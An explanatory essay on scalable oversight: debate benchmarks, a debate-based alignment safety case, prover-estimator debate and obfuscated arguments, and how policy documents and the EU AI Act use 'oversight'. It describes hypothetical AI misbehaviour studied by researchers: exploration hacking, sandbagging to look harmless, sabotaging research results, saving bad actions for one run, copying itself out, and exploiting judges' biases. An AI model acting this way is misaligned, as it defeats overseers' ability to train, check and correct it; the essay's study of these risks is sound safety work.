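In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) measured whether a protocol rewards honesty. They define scalable oversight as the problem of supplying human feedback to potentially superhuman models. They say researchers can look either for a training method that makes honesty the model's best policy or for a check that catches false statements when the model is in use. Their score measures incentives, so it fits the training approach more directly.

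Earlier debate experiments scored protocols by the judge's accuracy, but a judge can be accurate without providing any oversight. On a sample of school mathematics questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the right answer more than 90% of the time, so a judge who accepted every argument would also be right more than 90% of the time.

Their alternative is to run the protocol twice on each question. In one run an AI agent argues for the true answer, and in the other it argues for a false one. The agent score difference compares how far the judge believes it each time:

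score difference = log(belief in the true answer) − log(belief in the false answer)

If the judge gives the true answer a probability of 0.8 after hearing the case for it, and the false answer 0.6 after hearing the case for that one, the difference between the natural logs of the two probabilities is about 0.29. The credulous judge gives 1 both times, so the difference is 0.

In a small experiment, GPT-4o-mini judged 100 school mathematics questions, with stronger models as agents, some of which had a calculator. The team used a different scoring rule for these results. The score equals twice the gap between the two probabilities, so the maximum is 2.

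| Protocol | Average score difference |
|---|---|
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Judge alone, hearing no arguments | 1.24 |
| Agent argues one side, judge can't ask questions | 1.23 |
| Agent argues one side, judge can ask questions | 0.28 to 0.37 |

Debate narrowly performed best. The judge did far worse when questioning a one-sided agent than when working alone. Anthropic's sandwiching experiment also relied on conversation, but no one had told its chatbot to mislead people.

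Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues hoped to predict how protocols would perform with more capable agents by checking whether the score rises with an agent's persuasiveness. The score did rise for debate, but the trend is based on five agents and was steeper for one-sided argument without questions. They also point out that an average can hide a rare disaster, since a single piece of vulnerable code might let a model copy itself to an outside computer. They suggest later work look at a protocol's worst scores.

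### A safety case built on debate

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) starts from a decision a company would have to make about one system. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a stated setting. This one is a sketch because much of the evidence doesn't exist yet.

The imagined system is slightly better than people at AI research and works inside an AI company. It runs for perhaps twelve hours in a data centre with no outside connection, doing work that would take a person one or two weeks. It then sends back something like a research paper, and the company resets the data centre. The main worry is that it might sabotage research by reporting false results. A second copy, which only gives advice, would need its own similar argument.

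Buhl and colleagues describe scalable oversight as the problem of giving AI systems accurate feedback during training although human judges have limited skills and time. That covers both of the shortages that other definitions separate, but leaves out the evaluation of finished systems. Accurate feedback then supports only the second of the four claims that a developer must defend:

1. Training has reached a point where neither debater could do much better by playing differently.
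2. At that point, the system gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. The share of wrong answers stays small while the system is in use.
4. The system can't cause an unacceptable outcome with so few mistakes.

The main threat to claim 1 is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a successful move so that training never reinforces it. A debater might hold back a good objection to keep people from learning about it. Ruling this out requires "exploration guarantees", evidence that the model isn't passing up rewards. Buhl and colleagues have several ideas for getting this evidence but don't yet know how to get it reliably.

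For claim 2, nobody can check the system's answers directly, so Buhl and colleagues compare real debates with an imaginary exhaustive one that contains every argument and counterargument, with a human verdict at the end of each branch. Like the ideal judge in Google DeepMind's definition, nobody can consult this debate. The claim holds if real debates give nearly the same results as the exhaustive debate would, and if the exhaustive debate's results would mostly be true. As with weak labels, judges' consistent errors are a bigger worry than random ones, and Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts to secure.

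Claim 3 relies on continued training. Every answer and action goes through a debate even after release, and developers regularly retrain the system on the results. The company uses the finished research paper only if it survives several separate debates.

Claim 4 depends on how often the agent takes bad actions, as well as on the setting. For example, an agent might take 1,000 actions before each reset and need ten bad ones to sabotage a paper. If each action independently has a 0.1% chance of being bad, the chance of ten or more bad actions in one run is about one in ten million. At 1%, it is about 54%. In real sabotage, the bad actions wouldn't be independent, because a scheming system could save them for one run. Buhl and colleagues therefore assume the worst about every mistake and require that runs can't build on one another. They acknowledge that copies of the same system might coordinate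 anyway.

This argument needs more than a perfect training signal. The model could fail to explore, which breaks claim 1, or behave differently after training, which breaks claim 3. If a single mistake could be catastrophic, claim 4 fails however rare mistakes are. A shorter post, UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, divides the work between outer alignment, meaning that the training objective matches what developers want, and inner alignment, meaning that the system follows that objective. Debate, exploration guarantees, good human input and a solution to one known flaw in debate would give outer alignment. Continued training would then give enough inner alignment for settings where a few mistakes do little harm.

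Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument "is not strong with current techniques". They also leave open how far honest answers would lead to good actions, even if the argument were strong. Julian Michael raises a similar doubt in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, where he rejects the idea that people could solve alignment by simply asking a truthful model what to do.

### Arguments that nobody can refute

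The known flaw is obfuscated arguments, which Barnes and Christiano described in *Debate update* (2020) after running debates between people. A dishonest debater can build an argument in which both sides know there is a mistake but neither can find it.

Suppose, for example, that two large prime numbers are multiplied together. A quick test will show that the product is not prime. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime anyway, divides its possible factors into ten ranges, and asserts that each range contains no factor. At least one of those ten statements must be false. To say which, the honest debater has to find a factor, but nobody knows a fast way to do that for very large numbers on an ordinary computer, so the honest debater may pick the wrong range and lose.

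*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, June 2025) announced a protocol that removes this advantage. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of the full paper, defines scalable oversight as the problem of "how to provide accurate training supervision" on tasks too complex for people to understand and verify directly. By this definition, the rewards only have to make correct answers the best policy on average, so the judge doesn't have to reach the right verdict in every debate.

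The protocol gives the two debaters different jobs:

1. The prover answers the question and splits the supporting argument into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives a probability that each smaller claim is true.
3. The prover picks one of those claims and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach one simple enough for a person to judge.

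At each level, the protocol checks whether the estimator's new probabilities are consistent with the previous probability. The prover gains if there is an error in the direction it named and loses if the error is in the other direction. Bigger errors bring bigger gains and losses, and later rounds count for more.

The estimator no longer has to find the mistake. In a one-round version, suppose that exactly one of ten claims is false and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. The prover picks one at random and says that 90% is too low. The prover gains 0.1 if the claim is true, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false, so its average gain is zero.

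### What the proof covers

Under the main theorem, if the prover knows the answers to its own smaller claims and has a stable way of splitting up the argument, honesty guarantees it a certain average reward on nearly all questions, whatever the estimator does. Against any dishonest prover, the estimator has a strategy that holds the average reward close to that same amount multiplied by the prover's share of correct answers. If honesty earns 0.0625, a prover that is right 80% of the time can be held to about 0.05, even when nobody can identify the false claim.

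"Stable" here means that a number ρ limits how fast errors grow. If the probability of each smaller claim is off by at most one percentage point, the probability of the main claim may be off by at most ρ points. An argument with ten steps that must all be true has a ρ of 10, because small doubts about each step add up. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give an example of a more stable argument, in which two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works and the claim is that most studies do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4.

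The honest prover's guaranteed reward in a debate with d levels is 1/ρ^(d+1). With three levels, that is 1/256 when ρ is 4, but only 1/10,000 when ρ is 10. The smaller the reward, the more debates developers need to distinguish honest from dishonest play during training.

Without a stable argument, the protocol rejects true answers along with false ones. The researchers say the protocol needs stable arguments to be useful but not to be safe, and they don't know how many important questions have them. Mathematical proofs often depend on every step, so the researchers suggest that debaters might have to supply machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims and use this protocol for other claims.

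The original proof contained an error in its definition of stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected it, and the revised paper of July 2026 lists them among its authors.

There are two other reasons for caution about the claim that the estimator needs only slightly more computing effort than the prover. First, the bound on that effort contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of smaller claims at each level. This factor exceeds a billion when q is ten, so the result is meaningful only if q stays small. Second, the proof shows that a good estimator strategy exists but gives no practical way to find it, because its procedure needs access to the correct answers.

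### Replies and a first attempt at training

Beth Barnes, who with Christiano had described the original problem, praised the technical work in a reply to Brown-Cohen and Irving but did not think it should change many minds about obfuscated arguments. Barnes had wanted a way to tell honest but long and delicate arguments from dishonest ones. The new protocol rewards neither kind, and Barnes said it doesn't solve the examples in the 2020 post. Jacob Pfau, who worked on the safety case, suggested that many people would still learn something important from the result: obfuscation need only make debate less useful, not less safe. Barnes and Pfau disagree more about what would count as solving the problem than about the mathematics.

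Another commenter asked what happens if the prover can locate the flaw but the estimator can't. Irving replied that the theory assumes both have the same knowledge, as two copies of one model might. If the prover is a stronger or very different model, the guarantee no longer holds. This restricts which models can serve as the estimator. In the MIT games, by contrast, the overseer is usually the weaker model.

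In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train language models to play both roles, using reading-comprehension questions. Their main models had 1 billion parameters. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%, while the prover's average reward was mostly negative and its behaviour hardly changed. Models with 3 and 8 billion parameters did little better. In a sample debate, the smaller claims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support.

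Guan and Hou say this doesn't refute the theory, but they also call the failures "structural rather than artifacts of scale". The second statement is hard to accept, since their own limitations include small models, shallow debates and noisy rewards. They also didn't test hidden flaws. The experiment is good evidence that ordinary reinforcement learning won't easily reach the honest outcome with models this small, which is a problem for claim 1 of the safety case. We learn little from it about whether stronger models could use obfuscation to win.

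### From a win rate to a decision

A company can't use the MIT win rates directly in claim 4. In Backdoor Code, the system tries to plant a flaw every time because it is told to, but the safety case requires the share of all actions that do harm. If a system attempted sabotage in one action per 1,000 and the overseer stopped 10% of attempts, 0.9 harmful actions per 1,000 would get through. If it attempted sabotage every time, 900 would get through. The win rate also doesn't measure how much damage each failure does. PGR, OpenAI's measure of weak-to-strong training, has the same two gaps.

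Overman and Bayati avoid the first by setting the harm rate instead of estimating it. In a coding test with a 10% target, their method held the rate to 9.7%. But they concede that the correct verdicts the method needs would arrive only rarely in many realistic settings.

A bad score in a game can still expose a failure before deployment. If an overseer keeps losing to models that are cheating only because they were told to, there is little reason to trust it against a system with motives of its own. A good score is weaker evidence, because a system that wanted to look harmless could lose on purpose. Barnes argues that experiments with human judges should test whether the judges reach the right answer very reliably, not just whether a method beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin. By that standard, neither a 51.7% success rate in debate nor a slightly higher score difference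 than a judge working alone would count as much of a success.

The safety case can reveal a different kind of failure, because developers can see that the argument is incomplete if they have no evidence for one of its claims. Buhl and colleagues left some of the boxes for evidence blank. The theorem also provides a warning sign during training, since a prover whose average reward falls below the honest level has not learned what developers wanted. A high reward is reassuring only if the estimator is playing well, because a poor estimator would let a dishonest prover score highly too, so exploration guarantees are needed here too.

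Biases that human judges share are harder to detect with either approach. If judges consistently favour optimistic claims about new safety methods, a debater can win by making them, and the scores will still look good. In mathematics, researchers can compare verdicts with correct answers. For other subjects, Buhl and colleagues can only suggest checking that judgments look roughly reasonable and don't show known biases.

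*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects that AI researchers tend to prepare safety cases after development to justify releasing a system, whereas older safety-critical industries use them throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. This objection applies only partly to the debate sketch. The sketch was written before any such system existed, its gaps were used to choose research for UK AISI, and claim 3 would require fresh evidence for as long as the system was in use.

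## How policy documents and laws use "oversight"

In AI safety research, "oversight" usually concerns whether anyone can judge a system's work correctly, while in law it usually concerns whether a person is in a position to step in. Developers will encounter the legal usage if they ever have to show a safety case to a regulator. Scientists who write for governments use the word in both ways, sometimes in the same document.

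### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore has twice brought together researchers, AI companies and government institutes to agree on priorities for safety research. The first meeting produced *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025). The second, in May 2026, had more than 100 participants from 13 countries and produced a revised edition (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026).

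Both editions define scalable oversight as research on techniques that "may allow less capable systems to oversee and control more capable ones". Their examples are giving the weaker overseer more computing power and having capable systems debate each other. Both cite Engels and colleagues, who used a similar definition for their oversight games. The word "systems" leaves open whether any overseer is a person.

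Both editions also place scalable oversight in the chapter on control, which they define as monitoring a system after its creation and intervening where needed. That is an odd place for debate, which its inventors proposed mainly as a way to train systems. Song and colleagues discuss a training version of the problem in their chapter on development, where they ask how to use people's feedback to build automated stand-ins for human judges, but they don't call it scalable oversight. They list weak-to-strong generalisation as a separate priority and say the control chapter covers it, but that chapter has no entry for it.

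The definition stayed the same in 2026, but much around it changed.

| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Heading | The control problem for AI that matches or far exceeds people | Controlling and evaluating highly capable AI systems |
| Who should monitor an untrusted system | Trusted weaker systems | People together with relatively trusted weaker systems |
| Reliability of AI overseers | Not raised as a separate problem | A "core research gap", because nobody has verified that they are aligned |
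| Risk of increasing capabilities | Not mentioned | An explicit warning |

The third change reflects what AI companies now do. According to the 2026 edition, frontier developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI internally, including in safety evaluations, so their staff may struggle to understand the oversight itself.

The 2025 edition also had a separate entry on "human-centric oversight", which invoked Ashby's law. This principle from the study of control systems holds that a controller generally needs at least as much complexity as the thing it controls. For example, if code can have 1,000 kinds of flaw and a reviewer can recognise only 100, the reviewer will treat code with the other 900 as sound. Taken literally, the law suggests that weaker overseers can't control stronger systems. Supporters of debate could reply that the controller includes the opposing AI system as well as the human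 judge. Song and colleagues expected some limits to remain even when AI helps people. The corresponding section in 2026 drops the law and says only that human involvement is essential.

### How better oversight could make systems harder to oversee

The 2026 edition warns that scalable oversight techniques are "not uniquely useful for safety". They may increase risk to the extent that developers use them to build capabilities beyond what people can reliably monitor.

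The code review example shows how this could happen. A company can't usefully train a system on 5,000-line changes if its reviewers can't grade them. An AI critic lets the reviewers grade these changes, so the company trains the system on those grades, and the system learns to write larger and more intricate changes. Suppose that a year later a typical change has 50,000 lines and the reviewers can no longer follow even the critic's comments. The company then has a more capable system but understands less of the system's work than it did before it had the critic. Without the critic, the difficulty of grading would have slowed the training down.

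The warning applies only if the system's work goes beyond what the company's reviewers can follow. Otherwise, the company gets the benefit of the critic without this danger. The danger also comes mainly from training, which makes the placement under control even more awkward. A critic that only checks finished changes does not train the system, although it might lead the company to deploy a stronger system.

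The passage cites Ren and colleagues on safetywashing but gives no case in which oversight research left people less able to monitor a system. Kenton and colleagues found some evidence for the first half of the argument, since debate training slightly raised peak accuracy in their mathematics experiments. They did not measure whether the resulting model was harder for people to monitor.

### The International AI Safety Report

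Governments can also draw on the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the latest edition of a scientific assessment written with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. Its glossary has no entry for "scalable oversight", "human oversight" or "oversight", but it defines "human in the loop" as an approach in which people review and approve a system's actions before it carries them out.

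The chapter on safeguards nevertheless describes research on helping people evaluate solutions to complex tasks with AI assistance. This nearly matches Jan Leike's 2023 definition of scalable oversight and is close to Google DeepMind's amplified oversight. The chapter discusses this research alongside human feedback in training, so the oversight it describes concerns the training signal. One of its examples is a chatbot's advice on whether to prescribe the blood thinner warfarin to a 75-year-old woman with several conditions. Judging that advice takes medical expertise, and even an experienced doctor needs time and care to do it.

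The *International AI Safety Report* adds that these methods have limited reliability and that it is not publicly known how much they are used to train the most advanced models. This is more cautious than the claim by Bodkin and colleagues that no such use is on record.

Human oversight appears separately, in a list of tools for monitoring and control, where it means that people can override a system's decisions. Its stated weaknesses are the limited speed of human decisions and automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated systems without enough scrutiny. Although Yoshua Bengio, Stephen Casper and Sören Mindermann worked on both this assessment and the Singapore Consensus, the assessment puts AI-assisted judging under training, while the Consensus puts it under control.

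### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act is narrower. Article 14 covers only "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use to select job applicants. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

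The Act entered into force in 2024, but this duty doesn't apply yet because an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed it in July 2026. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026), the duty will apply to high-risk systems used in listed areas, such as recruitment, from 2 December 2027, and to high-risk AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as toys, from 2 August 2028.

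*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) lists most of the abilities that Article 14 of the Act requires overseers to have. Article 14 also requires that they be able to stop the system. An ordinary coding assistant probably isn't high-risk, but suppose that one is because an electricity network depends on it for safety.

| Overseers must be able to | In the code review | Does this require finding the hidden flaw? |
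|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for anomalies | The reviewer knows the system makes more mistakes with encryption, and gets an alert when it behaves unusually | No |
| Stay aware of automation bias | The company has taught the reviewer that people approve AI-written code too readily | No |
| Interpret its output correctly | The reviewer knows what the summary and test results mean | Only on a strict reading |
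| Disregard, override or reverse its output | The reviewer can reject a change, or undo it later | No |
| Intervene or stop it | The reviewer can halt the system and leave the last working version running | No |

The reviewer who has never used the encryption library could have all these abilities and still approve the change that exposes customer data. The company would arguably have met its duty without using critique, debate or any other method for judging work beyond the reviewer's competence.

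A court might read the article more strictly and decide that someone who can't tell safe encryption from unsafe encryption isn't overseeing the system "effectively", or can't interpret its output correctly. The article requires these abilities only as far as is appropriate and proportionate, which leaves some room for a looser reading. On the strict reading, companies would need either reviewers with more expertise or a method that helps the reviewers they have. The law would then create demand for scalable oversight without describing how to do it.

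Suppose another developer trains its coding system with debate, and the verdicts during training nearly always match the ground truth. After training, the company lets the system install its own changes overnight. Nobody can reject or undo the changes, or safely stop the system. The system fails Article 14, even if its code is far better than the first company's. Adding a chain of AI overseers would fit the Singapore definition of scalable oversight, but it wouldn't satisfy the Act, which requires human overseers.

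### Approving an action and judging it well

Writers on human oversight often classify it by where the person stands in the process. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) follows a taxonomy in which a person is "in the loop" if the process cannot produce any output without their contribution, as when a reviewer must approve every change. A person is "on the loop" if they can correct or override a process that runs without them, as when an engineer watches the system install changes and can undo them. Neither label indicates how often that person would spot a flaw.

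*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats human oversight as one of several safety layers because oversight can't address every risk. The oversight personnel it describes include people trained to take over from a system and experts who evaluate individual outputs. Of these two jobs, only evaluating outputs resembles the task that critique and debate are meant to help with.

The two meanings are easy to confuse partly because one click by a reviewer can serve both. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* traces the phrase "human in the loop" to several traditions. In aviation the person prevents unintended harm, in autonomous weapons the person authorises serious actions, and in machine learning the person's responses can become training data. When our reviewer clicks to reject a change, the click blocks the change and may also become a training label.

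Regulators and companies also face the problem of judging hard work when they try to make human approval practical for AI agents. A companion to the 2026 Singapore Consensus says that people can't approve every action an agent takes. Its version of human oversight combines approval at important points with monitoring, batch review, and help from AI. It reports that Anthropic and Perplexity have both identified "approval fatigue" as a weakness, because users who see many confirmation prompts start approving them without scrutiny. One response it describes is to relax approval requirements for agents that prove reliable.

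That response depends on someone judging reliability correctly. Suppose an agent submits 200 changes, five of which have encryption flaws that the reviewer can't recognise. The reviewer approves all 200, so the agent's record looks perfect and the company lets it make similar changes without approval. Every step had human oversight in the legal sense, but the company ended up reducing its scrutiny of work that needed more.

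### A citation that changes the meaning

Xie and Cullen (2025) combine the two senses in *Beyond Procedural Compliance*. They argue that laws such as the AI Act call for effective human oversight but rest on the assumption that people already have the necessary skills. They want schools, professional training and lifelong learning to develop those skills. In their account, "scalable oversight" arises when the capacity for reflection and ethical judgment spreads through society, so that people in many roles can recognise when an AI system needs scrutiny.

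They cite a 2024 paper by Kenton and colleagues for the claim that oversight must become a "distributed social capacity". The 2024 Kenton paper usually cited on scalable oversight tested whether weak language models could judge the answers of stronger ones. Its judges were AI models, so it did not test whether education makes the public better at overseeing AI.

Xie and Cullen explain what they mean by the term, and their case for education doesn't depend on that citation. The citation seems to have caused no harm, but it could lead a reader to think that experiments on debate support a programme of public education, or that such a programme would help people check work that even experts can't judge.

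The same confusion could do more damage in a decision about a real system. A regulator who took a reviewer with a stop button as evidence of scalable oversight might let the first company's coding system do work that nobody there could judge. The reviewer would have no reason to press the button, because the flawed change would look fine. If the second company offered its debate results as proof of human oversight, a regulator might accept high accuracy in training in place of the power to stop the system when it made a mistake.
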